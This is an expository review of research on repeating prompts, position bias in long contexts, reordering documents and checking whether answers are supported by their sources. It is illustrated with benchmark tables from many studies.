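If repeating the question is too little and repeating everything is expensive, it may be possible to repeat only the parts that matter. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, tried this by adding about 15 percent of the prompt's tokens to its end. They selected the tokens that the model would find hardest to predict from the text before them, using the negative log-likelihood as the score:

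NLL(t) = −log P(t | all earlier tokens)

A token to which the model assigns a probability of 0.9 gets a score of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets 4.6. In the museum notice, "forty" would probably score high, because many other numbers could precede "minutes before closing". The reasoning is that repeating such a word should add the most, because it is hard to infer from the surrounding text.

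Computing exact scores requires a full pass through the model. To reduce this computation, Widjaja and colleagues trained a small network, separately for each model, to predict the highest-scoring tokens from what the model has computed partway through its layers. The method then adds the phrase "Pay attention to these key tokens" and the selected tokens after the original prompt. For a question about farmers who hunt the hawks that prey on their chickens, the added text begins "Wyoming were concerned some chickens prey grouped hunted until". These fragments make little sense alone, but the original sentences are still in the prompt.

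The main results are for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | No repetition | Full repetition | Partial repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 79.8 | 82.8 | 81.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 76.6 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| MMLU | 62.5 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| MedQA | 47.5 | 51.0 | 50.3 |
| SciQ | 90.3 | 92.9 | 92.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 27.8 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| GSM8K | 84.2 | 87.3 | 85.5 |
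| Average | 66.9 | 68.5 | 68.3 |

On average, partial repetition kept most of the gain. Full repetition did better on five of the seven benchmarks but lost accuracy on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two broad tests of academic and professional knowledge. The half-point drop on MMLU-Pro could be chance, but the 2.2-point drop on MMLU probably isn't, because the researchers used the complete test set of about 14,000 questions. So although Leviathan and colleagues found no losses, that result doesn't hold for every model and benchmark. Widjaja and colleagues suggest that the longer input may itself have reduced accuracy somewhat, a problem that partial repetition would mostly avoid.

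In a separate test on ARC, repeating surprising tokens helped much more than repeating random or highly predictable ones. But the exact wording may not be essential. Adding a short summary of the prompt, written by the model, instead of the repeated tokens gave an average of 67.9, 0.4 points below partial repetition.

A surprising word isn't necessarily relevant to the question, though. If the documents come before the question, each word's score depends only on the text before it, so the question can't affect the score. In a RAG prompt, an unusual number in an irrelevant document could be repeated as readily as the number that answers the question. None of the seven benchmarks in the table tests this, because none supplies a set of competing documents.

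For longer inputs, the researchers used RULER, a collection of synthetic long-context tasks, with 1,300 questions. Here they repeated 30 percent of the tokens and added neighboring words to preserve some local meaning.

| Length of the context | No repetition | Full repetition | Partial repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 77.7 | 79.2 | 80.0 |
| 8,000 tokens | 80.0 | 82.3 | 83.8 |
| 16,000 tokens | 72.3 | 72.3 | 73.2 |

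At 16,000 tokens, full repetition no longer helped. Partial repetition was still 0.9 points ahead, but that is less than the standard error of a score based on 1,300 questions. These results suggest that repetition can help a small model with inputs of several thousand tokens, but they give little reason to expect much benefit with longer inputs.

Widjaja and colleagues also ran the test that Leviathan and colleagues had proposed, keeping only the second copy in the KV cache. If the gains came only from better encoding, they should have survived, but the average fell to 64.4 percent, below the score for a single copy. The model kept about half of its gain on ARC and nearly all of it on MedQA, but its GSM8K score fell to 76.6 percent. This is weak evidence that the first copy remains useful after the model has processed the second. Models don't normally train with the beginning of their context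 removed, so removing it could disrupt them for unrelated reasons.

### What a second copy costs

The extra compute and memory that repetition requires depend on the length of the prompt. Under causal attention, the model compares each token with itself and every earlier token, so a prompt of L tokens requires about L²/2 comparisons in each attention head. The KV cache grows in proportion to L. The following figures are for a prompt of 10,000 tokens and leave out the short phrase that introduces a partial copy.

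| Form | Tokens in the cache | Comparisons per attention head | Attention cost relative to one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 10,000 | 50 million | 1 |
| Full repetition | 20,000 | 200 million | 4 |
| Partial repetition, 15% | 11,500 | 66 million | 1.32 |

Total computation during prefill rises less steeply, because much of the other work grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. The prompts in the main tests by Widjaja and colleagues averaged 235 tokens, and for these a full copy roughly doubled the total. Partial repetition still used 79 percent as much computation as full repetition, even though it repeats so little, because choosing the tokens also takes computation. The memory saving was larger, with a cache about 59 percent the size of full repetition's.

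Users may not notice the extra work on short prompts. Leviathan and colleagues found no increase in response time except with the two Claude models, which took longer on very long requests. The models' answers stayed about the same length. But the model has to read from the larger cache for every token it writes, so a second copy of a long document adds to the work of generating a long answer too. A prompt that fills more than half of the model's context window can't be repeated in full.

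Repeating the prompt is easily worth the extra computation on a list of names, where the gain is 76 points. For a 10,000-token document, where the likely gain might be a point or two, using the same computation for reasoning may be better.

### Why the gains shrink when models reason

Leviathan and colleagues also ran 28 tests in which they asked the models to think step by step. Repeating the prompt improved results in five tests, worsened them in one and made no significant difference in 22. They had expected this, because a model that reasons often repeats part of the request on its own.

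Zhang and colleagues mainly study repeated images, but they also made a more direct comparison with a text-only model, Qwen2.5-32B. They gave it each question once or twice, with either an instruction to return only the answer or the benchmark's default prompt, which lets the model reason first.

| Benchmark | Answer only, one copy | Answer only, gain from repetition | Reasoning allowed, one copy | Reasoning allowed, gain from repetition |
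|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 93.80 | +1.60 | 95.80 | +0.80 |
| GSM8K | 39.80 | +7.51 | 95.60 | +0.08 |
| MATH-500 | 40.00 | +4.40 | 80.20 | +1.40 |
| OlympiadBench | 20.46 | +1.72 | 48.36 | +0.69 |
| MMLU-Pro | 57.67 | +0.21 | 68.78 | +0.36 |
| Average | 50.35 | +3.09 | 77.75 | +0.67 |

The average gain fell from 3.09 to 0.67 points. Allowing the model to reason, without any repetition, raised the average by 27.4 points. Reasoning is the better choice on tasks like these when there is time for it.

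When reasoning was allowed, repetition helped less partly because the model already answered 95.6 percent of the GSM8K questions correctly, which left little to improve. The share of errors removed is a fairer comparison. On MATH-500, repetition removed about 7 percent of errors both with and without reasoning. Across all five benchmarks, the share fell from about 6 percent without reasoning to about 3 percent with it, while the raw gain fell by more than three quarters. These shares are imprecise because so few errors were left. The gain of 1.4 points on MATH-500, for example, amounts to seven questions.

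Something besides the ceiling therefore seems to reduce the benefit, and the model's own restating of the question is a good candidate. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to detect when a model opens its reasoning by restating the problem. The three open models they tested, all trained to reason at length, did this on 71 to 86 percent of GSM8K problems, depending on the model.

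For one of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, answers were right 63.8 percent of the time when the reasoning began with a restatement and 57.2 percent when it didn't. The researchers didn't match the two groups for difficulty, so the model might have restated easier problems more often. To test for a causal effect, they took problems that a model had answered wrongly, cut its reasoning off halfway, and let it continue either directly or after the inserted text "now I need to look back at the question again:".

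| How the reasoning continued | DeepSeek model, correct | Qwen3-8B, correct | Qwen3-8B-Base, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 15.9% | 21.3% | 10.6% |
| After the inserted phrase | 26.2% | 29.3% | 10.6% |

The phrase helped both reasoning models but made no difference to the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions or to reason. It cued the model to return to the question but didn't repeat the question. The comparison version had nothing inserted, so some of the gain might come from any interruption that makes a model reconsider, whatever its wording. The experiment also started only from wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often the phrase would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

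In another experiment, Hao and colleagues inserted the reminder and the original question partway through the reasoning. This did better on two sets of competition problems than inserting filler words such as "So" and "Hmm", which suggests that the content of the reminder matters.

They also fine-tuned models on two versions of the same worked solutions, one that opened by restating the problem and one that didn't. Qwen3-8B-Base reached 94.2 percent on GSM8K after training with the restatements and 90.8 percent after training without them. The DeepSeek model didn't clearly benefit. With the restatements, it scored 2.3 points lower under strict matching of the answer format and 0.2 points higher under flexible matching.

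The attention patterns suggest that the DeepSeek model may work mainly from its own restatement of the question. In correct solutions, it gave 13.7 percent of its last-layer attention to the opening of its own reasoning, compared with 10.4 percent in wrong ones. Attention to the original question was nearly the same in both, at 5.8 and 5.5 percent. If the model does rely on its restatement, an accurate one could keep later steps close to the problem, while a mistake in it could carry through to the answer. The same study found that an opening restatement made the rest of the reasoning more probable in both right and wrong solutions, so a restatement can make an argument more coherent without making it correct.

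A second copy of the input can still help when a model reasons step by step. When Xu and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 to think step by step, rereading still improved its arithmetic score by 2.2 points. Widjaja and colleagues allowed Qwen2.5-3B enough output to write out its steps, and it gained 3.1 points on GSM8K from full repetition. These older or smaller models may have been worse at returning to the question on their own. Repeating images also still helped in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, perhaps because a model can restate a question in its written reasoning but can't reproduce an image there.

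### Tests on newer models

There appear to be few independent replications on newer models. Leviathan and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before, which stronger ones have since replaced. Zhang and colleagues tested models released in 2026, but only with images, and their text-only comparison used an older model.

Widjaja and colleagues come closest to a replication on text. Their tests included Gemma 4-E4B, a small open model that Google released in 2026. It scored 74.0 percent on MMLU with one copy of the prompt and 72.9 percent with two. Partial repetition raised its score to 75.8 percent, and adding a machine-compressed version of the prompt raised it to 76.1 percent. One small model's results on a general knowledge test aren't enough to tell whether a full second copy helps a leading model read a document. But full repetition also lowered Qwen2.5-3B's MMLU score, and the two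 losses are a reason to test it on a new model before making it the default.

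## Experiments that move or copy material within a long context

Some of the benefit of repeating a whole prompt could come from position alone, since repetition puts a copy of every passage closer to the answer. A model has position bias if its answers depend on where material appears in the input as well as on its content.

### The original experiment

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard test of position bias. It used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. That paragraph was placed among 9, 19 or 29 distractors, with the question at the end. A search system had ranked the distractors as the most relevant passages that did not contain the answer, which made them hard to dismiss. Only the position of the answer paragraph changed between conditions.

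The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 20 documents, along with scores for no documents and for the answer paragraph alone.

| Model | Answer first | Answer tenth | Answer last | No documents | Answer paragraph only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 53.8 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 68.6 | 55.3 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 56.8 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
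| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |

Plotted against the position of the answer, GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores form a U, with the lowest in the middle. The usual name for this pattern is now "lost in the middle". When the paragraph containing the answer came tenth, the model did slightly worse than when it was given no documents at all.

The other models fit the "lost in the middle" description less well. Accuracy varied by less than five points across positions for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, and LongChat-13B did better when the answer was at the start but not when it was at the end. Adding 19 distractors lowered MPT-30B-Instruct's accuracy by at least 25 points wherever the answer was placed, a much larger effect than that of position.

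Liu and colleagues also ran a lookup test that a model can't answer from its training. They gave the models a list of up to 300 pairs of random strings and asked for the partner of one string. When the matching pair was at the worst position in the longest list, GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) was right 45.6 percent of the time. When the string to look up appeared both before and after the list, the model got every answer right.

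Placing the query both before and after the material barely changed the results with Wikipedia paragraphs. Shaier and colleagues later found a similar result when they put the question on both sides of a passage. When the query is a random string, a model that has already read it can look for an exact match as it processes the list. An ordinary question rarely matches the wording of its answer so closely, which may be why the early copy helped much less.

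*Mixing Matters* (2026) uses a stricter version of the design, with ten documents and every question tested at all ten positions. It defines primacy as accuracy at the start minus accuracy in the middle, and recency as accuracy at the end minus accuracy in the middle. By these definitions, GPT-3.5-Turbo had a primacy of 22.0 points and a recency of 9.4 in the 2023 experiment. In one of the checks in *Mixing Matters*, on 200 questions, changing only the order of the distractors moved average accuracy by up to 2.3 points, so a position effect of that size is hard to distinguish from the effect of an arbitrary shuffle.

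### The size of the effect in newer models

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 20-document test with eight newer models. They used 500 questions in each of four languages, placed the answer document at five positions, and kept the question last. The table gives the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst positions, with reasoning mode off.

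| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

In English, the gap was 6.8 points for the smallest model and at most 3.5 for the others, compared with 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. Even these figures somewhat overstate the effect, because the highest of five scores will slightly exceed the lowest even if position makes no difference, and two points is only about ten questions in 500. But most of the models did better with the answer document at the start or end than in the middle. Chance alone wouldn't produce this pattern in so many models, so a small effect probably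 remains.

The gaps averaged 4.6 points in both Arabic and Spanish, compared with 3.1 in English. DeepSeek-V4 varied by 2.7 points in English and 6.2 in Arabic. Testing only in English can therefore make a model look more even-handed than it is for many of its users.

The new test was also easier than the old one. Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random from the same dataset, so most had nothing to do with the question. Search software returns passages that resemble the question, which are harder to rule out. But this can't be the whole reason for the smaller gaps, because Liu and colleagues also tried random distractors, and their models still did worst when the answer was in the middle of the context.

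The twenty short documents in the 2023 experiment came to about 3,000 tokens, which isn't a long context by current standards. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with the most recent text. In long inputs, they often used material in the middle more easily than material at the start, so the advantage for early material in the U-shaped pattern often disappeared.

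The effect of position also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test of long documents, accuracy on tasks involving single words or paragraphs was lowest in the middle. But when models had to fill in a missing sentence, most did best in the middle. The study attributes this to shallow cues such as overlapping words rather than better reading of the middle.

Position bias also occurs with short inputs. Li and colleagues placed the correct option at each position from A through D in short multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English and by 20.8 in Chinese, even though the model could write out its steps before answering.

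With reasoning mode on, the two DeepSeek models' results varied less with the position of the answer document. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better in reasoning mode. In 25 of them, the ordinary mode had failed to resolve conflicting information in the documents. In 18, it had cited relevant documents but missed the most relevant one, and in the other 22 there was no clear cause. So reasoning seems to help partly by making the model compare its sources, which is closer to evidence of greater faithfulness than a higher accuracy score alone. But the sample included only questions on which reasoning mode did better, so it can't show how often reasoning led the model away from the right document.

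### Moving the question instead of the source

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026; not the team that tested repeated images) reports much larger effects from moving the task itself. Each prompt contained one target problem, usually a grade-school math problem from GSM8K, placed either in the middle of filler or at the end.

The researchers used three kinds of filler: other math problems with worked solutions, other math problems without answers, and unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news. The prompts were about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens long. They tested nine models, but used the unrelated prose with only the five older ones.

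Two more versions, both at 8,000 tokens, included the problem twice. One had both copies in the middle, and the other had one in the middle and one at the end. The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers with the filler that had harmed it most, which was worked solutions for Qwen 2.5-7B and unanswered problems for the others.

| Model | End | Middle | Two copies in the middle | Middle and end |
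|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 90 | 4 | 4 | 94 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 98 | 22 | 70 | 98 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 44 | 68 | 100 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 | 64 | 74 | 92 |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 64 | 86 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94 | 80 | 94 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 68 | 72 | 96 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 94 | 40 | 92 | 96 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98 | 78 | 84 | 98 |

Each condition had 50 problems. MiMo-v2-Flash solved 49 when the problem came last and 11 when it was in the middle. Adding a second copy in the middle raised the count to 35, recovering 24 of the 38 lost answers without moving the problem to a better position. Adding the copy at the end instead raised the count to 49.

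Repeating the problem without moving it to a better position helped some models much more than others. It restored Kimi k2.5's accuracy almost completely and did nothing for Qwen 2.5-7B. Averaged over the nine models, accuracy was 52 percent with one copy in the middle, 72 percent with two copies there, and 96 percent with one copy in the middle and another at the end. Accuracy was also 96 percent when the problem appeared only at the end, so keeping a copy in the middle adds nothing if the problem can be moved to the end.

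At 64,000 tokens, the loss depended heavily on the filler. The next table shows the change in percentage points when the problem moved from the end to the middle. DeepSeek-V3.2 was given slightly shorter prompts to leave room for its reasoning.

| Model | Worked solutions | Unanswered problems | Unrelated prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
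| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −54 | Not tested |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −50 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −18 | Not tested |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −34 | Not tested |

Three of the four newer models (GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6) performed well when the context contained worked solutions, but all four lost accuracy when it contained unanswered problems. Reasoning mode didn't reliably prevent these losses, which didn't correspond to whether it was on (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Kimi-K2.6) or off (GLM-5.1).

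Longer prompts often lowered scores, but not steadily. Among unanswered problems, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 22 percent of the middle problems at 8,000 tokens, 76 percent at 32,000 and 4 percent at 64,000. Such swings make it risky to predict a model's behavior at one length from its score at another.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the end-copy test at 64,000 tokens, using worked solutions as filler, on the four older models that had lost accuracy at that length.

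| Model | End | Middle | Middle and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94 | 0 | 84 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 | 8 | 96 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 | 56 | 78 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98 | 92 | 96 |

Adding a copy at the end fully restored MiMo-v2-Flash's score and nearly restored Kimi k2.5's, but Qwen 2.5-7B and GLM-4.7-FlashX scored 10 and 12 points lower than they did with only the end copy. These gaps are five and six problems out of 50, so they could be chance. If they are real, the middle copy must have done some harm, because the same prompt without it scored higher. The researchers didn't run this test on the newer models.

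With 50 problems, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points. The largest losses are far outside that margin, but many of the smaller ones are within it. Results also differed between random samples in one case, where DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 76 percent of the middle problems surrounded by unanswered ones in the first sample and 90 percent in the second.

The team also tested ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, at 8,000 tokens with worked solutions as filler. All nine models did worse with the target question in the middle, by 6 to 40 points, but only Qwen 2.5-7B's loss was statistically significant. Adding a copy of the question at the end brought every model to at least the score it got with the question only at the end. Even with the target question last, the three models tested with unanswered questions as filler scored 28 to 46 points lower than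 with no filler.

### What moving the question can show about grounding

The two 2026 studies moved different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether position still matters. Li and colleagues moved a source document and always put the question last, so the model knew what to look for when it began its answer. Zhang and colleagues moved the question, so the model also had to work out which of many questions to answer.

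The wrong answers support this reading. Zhang and colleagues compared the five older models' errors with the answers to the filler problems. When the target was in the middle, 76 percent of wrong answers matched one of these, compared with 22 percent when it was at the end. Many answers are small whole numbers, so some matches are coincidences. But for Qwen 2.5-7B at 8,000 tokens with worked solutions, every wrong answer matched the last filler problem's answer, as if the model had repeated the nearest solution.

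The facts in the target problem don't support an answer to a different question, so in that sense the copy at the end made answers more faithful as well as more accurate. The experiment is also a good reason to put the question or instruction after long material that contains other questions, such as a set of emails or an exam paper.

This experiment can't show whether copying a source to the end of the context keeps a model closer to that source once the model has identified the question. A GSM8K problem contains both the facts and the question, and the researchers moved them together, so either one could have caused the recovery. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to leave a document in the middle of the context and copy only the question to the end in one test, then only the relevant passage in another. GSM8K's short numerical answers also leave little room for unsupported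 claims.

Zhang and colleagues present the end copy as a diagnostic test, not as a fix, because it makes the target more recent, more frequent and more prominent all at once. The version with two copies in the middle helps separate repetition from position, because it repeats the target without placing it near the answer. Its mixed results suggest that both matter and that their relative importance depends on the model.

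### Reordering instead of copying

Software can move a badly placed document without adding the tokens of a second copy, but it first has to identify which document to move. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023), in *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models*, used the model's own attention to choose. They had noticed that a model usually gives the relevant document more attention than a distractor at the same position, even when it answers wrongly.

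Attention sorting works in four steps:

1. The model processes the question and all the documents, and begins its answer with a single token.
2. Software adds up how much attention that token gave to each document.
3. It rearranges the documents so that those with the most attention come last, where these models use text best.
4. It repeats the process as often as needed, and the model then answers from the final order.

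One sort may not be enough because attention depends on position as well as relevance. A relevant document near the start may receive more attention than its neighbors but less than an irrelevant document near the end. The first sort would then move it only partway, and it would start the next sort from a better position.

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this with biographies of fictional people. For inputs of 30,000 tokens (about 180 biographies), sorting more than doubled the accuracy of two small models that strongly favored text near the end of the input.

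*Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeated sorting works only because it gradually corrects for position. An automated research system designed and ran the experiments. The software estimated how much attention each position attracts regardless of content, using the documents that received less attention, which were probably distractors. It then subtracted this amount from each document's score before a single sort. If position were the only obstacle, one corrected sort should have matched five ordinary ones.

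| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One sort | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One sort, corrected for position | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five sorts | 95.5% | 70.7% |

For the first model, one ordinary sort already moved the relevant document almost to the end, which left nothing to correct. For the second, the correction closed only 37 percent of the gap between one sort and five. That figure may be too high, because the researchers chose the method's settings on the same questions they used to score it. Each new sort makes the model process the documents again in a different order, which may improve the estimate of which one is relevant, but the study didn't measure that.

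These are small models from 2023 with an unusually strong preference for recent text. Attention sorting can help much less when a model's accuracy varies by only two or three points across positions. It also requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide, and the whole input must be processed again after every sort.

A simpler rule, such as always placing the most important document last, avoids these drawbacks but may not transfer from one prompt to another, because the effect of position depends partly on the prompt. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) gave Gemma 4 two texts that disagreed and varied both their order and the headings that introduced them. In the cleanest comparison, changing the headings multiplied the odds of an answer by about 2.9 (a shift of 1.054 nats in the log-odds), while changing the order multiplied them by about 1.3 (0.265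 nats). The effect of order also varied at least fivefold depending on the wording of the headings and how much text the two sources shared.

### Questions that need several documents

Some questions depend on several documents, so there is no single best one to move. Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born, and one document names the director while another gives that person's birthplace. If the birthplace document comes first, a model with causal attention encodes it without access to the document that names the director. Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models*, call this the misordered context problem.

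To measure the effect of document order, Yu and colleagues took questions that require two, three or four documents, removed all distractors and tried every possible order (24 for four documents). They scored answers with F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer. For the four small open models they tested, the best order scored at least 10 points higher than the worst, and up to 26 points higher on the questions that needed more documents. They identified the best and worst orders by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, so some of this gap comes from picking extremes after the fact. A real system couldn't choose the best order this way because it wouldn't have the correct answer in advance.

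Their remedy was to repeat the whole context. They proved that k copies of a context contain its k relevant documents in every possible order, though other text may lie between them. If the documents appear as C, B, A and the reasoning needs A, B, C, the model can use A from the first copy, B from the second and C from the third. Two copies are always enough when there are two relevant documents.

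The results for HotpotQA, where each question needs two documents, can test this explanation. Bridge questions require a chain of reasoning, as in the film example. Comparison questions compare two things, such as two people's ages, so the order should matter less. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Bridge, one copy | Bridge, two copies | Comparison, one copy | Comparison, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
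| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.2 | 66.8 | 49.3 | 46.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1 | 45.8 | 34.4 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.7 | 70.3 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 44.2 | 49.7 | 26.4 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.7 | 72.7 | 66.9 | 64.7 |

All five models improved on bridge questions, while four of the five got worse on comparison questions. We would expect this if the second copy helped by supplying a better order. But a third copy raised Phi-3.5-mini's comparison score to 41.4, which is hard to explain by order alone.

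Some of the gain could also have come from repeating the question. Yu and colleagues put the question before the documents, so in the single-copy version it was far from the answer. The repeated version gave the question again after the first set of documents. Ruling out this explanation would require a comparison with the question placed last.

Other results also suggest that order is only part of the cause. On another set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 42.4 with one copy of the documents and 54.1 with two. The average rose slightly, to 56.0, when the second copy listed the documents in reverse or random order. It was 53.8 when the model's own summaries of the documents replaced the second copy, so an exact repeat is apparently unnecessary here too.

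Repetition also reduced the effect of position. Yu and colleagues moved the relevant documents as a block through a longer list of documents. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini did worst with the block in the middle when the list appeared once, but their scores barely changed with position when it appeared twice. For small models, then, repeating the full list can make up for not knowing where the relevant material is.

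A weak system improved with repetition but remained unreliable. When Llama-3.1-8B received up to 100 retrieved documents, repetition raised its score from 12.9 to 17.0 on two-document questions and from 6.7 to 9.1 on four-document questions. As with repetition of the whole prompt, the gains shrank when a stronger model reasoned first. GPT-4o mini gained 7.2 points on two-document questions when it answered directly and 1.7 when it wrote out its steps.

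### Why position matters

One group of explanations starts from the architecture. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026), each input token's influence on the answer depends on three factors. Causal attention favors early tokens. Residual connections, which add each layer's result to what a token already holds, favor recent ones, as do most methods of encoding token positions.

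An example with three tokens shows how this can produce a U. Suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, and the third token is the answer position. After one layer, the third token draws a third of its content from each token. In the next layer, the first token's influence grows because the second and third tokens already contain some of its content. Without residual connections, the three tokens contribute 61, 28 and 11 percent of the answer position's content after two layers. If each token instead keeps half of its own content at every layer, the shares become 32, 24 and 44 percent, with the lowest in the middle.

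An earlier theory based on attention alone predicted that with enough layers the first token would have all the influence, but real models don't behave that way. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated the strength of the residual connections at each layer and compared the predicted influence with measurements in 30 combinations of models and datasets. Their predictions had an average error about 85 percent lower than the attention-only theory's. They don't claim that every model must have a U-shaped curve, and their theory leaves out training and the meaning of the text.

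Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, found direct evidence that some of the positional bias doesn't depend on meaning. They slid a ten-word window along eight texts and measured how much each position contributed to the model's prediction of the next word. The pattern was nearly identical when they scrambled the words, with correlations above 0.99. Recent words also became more dominant in later layers. However, predicting the next word is a much simpler task than answering from documents, and attending to the last few words naturally helps with it.

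Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that in web pages, books and code, the most useful clues to the next token are usually nearby, so a model learns in training to favor recent text. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) likewise attributes models' trouble using information in the middle of long inputs to training that never teaches them that any position may hold crucial information. It trained Mistral-7B on questions whose answers lay in short segments throughout long inputs, which greatly reduced the problem.

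Ordinary training on long texts can also help. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed one model, Hunyuan-A13B, through such training. In inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model was at first especially poor at predicting answers between 30 and 80 percent of the way through, but it improved as training continued. The architecture may therefore create a weakness that training can largely overcome, which would explain why the gaps that Li and colleagues measured are so much smaller than those from 2023.

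Neither explanation fully accounts for the losses when the question moves. At 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash lost 88 points when the question was in the middle of worked solutions and none when it was in the middle of unrelated prose, although the architecture, training and position were the same. The surrounding text must have caused most of that loss because it contained other problems for the model to answer.

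## Experiments that check answers against the source

There is little direct evidence on whether re-presenting a source reduces unsupported claims. There seems to be no published experiment that gives a model its source twice, lets it write a free-form answer and checks each claim against the source, although one could easily go unnoticed in such a large literature. The closest experiments either repeat part of a source but use a weaker measure of support, or check support more carefully but vary something other than repetition, such as the order of the documents or the wording of the instructions.

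### How researchers score support

The usual method is to split an answer into claims, each a single factual statement, and check every claim against the source. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a simple program to split the answers and a language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, to check the claims. The checker's score for a claim is:

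P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

Here P("Yes") is the probability that the checker answers "Yes" when asked whether the source supports the claim. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.12 and "No" has 0.28, the score is 0.3. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the claim counts as unsupported.

Splitting text into claims can leave supported and unsupported statements together. One claim in the study was that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the 15 years but not the date. Because the program had left both statements in one claim, which scored 0.00, the supported statement counted as an error too.

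Mulakkayala and colleagues tested the checker on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the words that the source doesn't support. Of 6,921 claims, 1,206 overlapped a marked passage. The checker caught 1,035 of these (86 percent) but also flagged 1,549 claims that nobody had marked, so only 40 percent of its flags were correct.

Errors of this size would hide much of any benefit from repetition. Suppose a second copy of the source halved the true share of unsupported claims, from 10 to 5 percent. This checker caught 86 percent of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 27 percent of supported ones, so the share of claims it flagged would fall only from 33 to 30 percent.

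Other researchers ask a model to judge a whole answer at once. Mulakkayala and colleagues had three models judge 916 answers before and after software edited the flagged claims. The software deleted the claims or, where possible, replaced them with source text or rewrote them. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each judge found unsupported content.

| Judge | Unchanged | Claims deleted | Replaced with source text | Rewritten |
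|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 97.7 |

All three judges ranked the methods the same way, but their counts of faulty answers varied widely. The human annotators had found unsupported content in 81 percent of the unchanged answers, a lower share than any of the judges found. Faithfulness scores are therefore more useful for comparing conditions under the same judge than for comparing studies.

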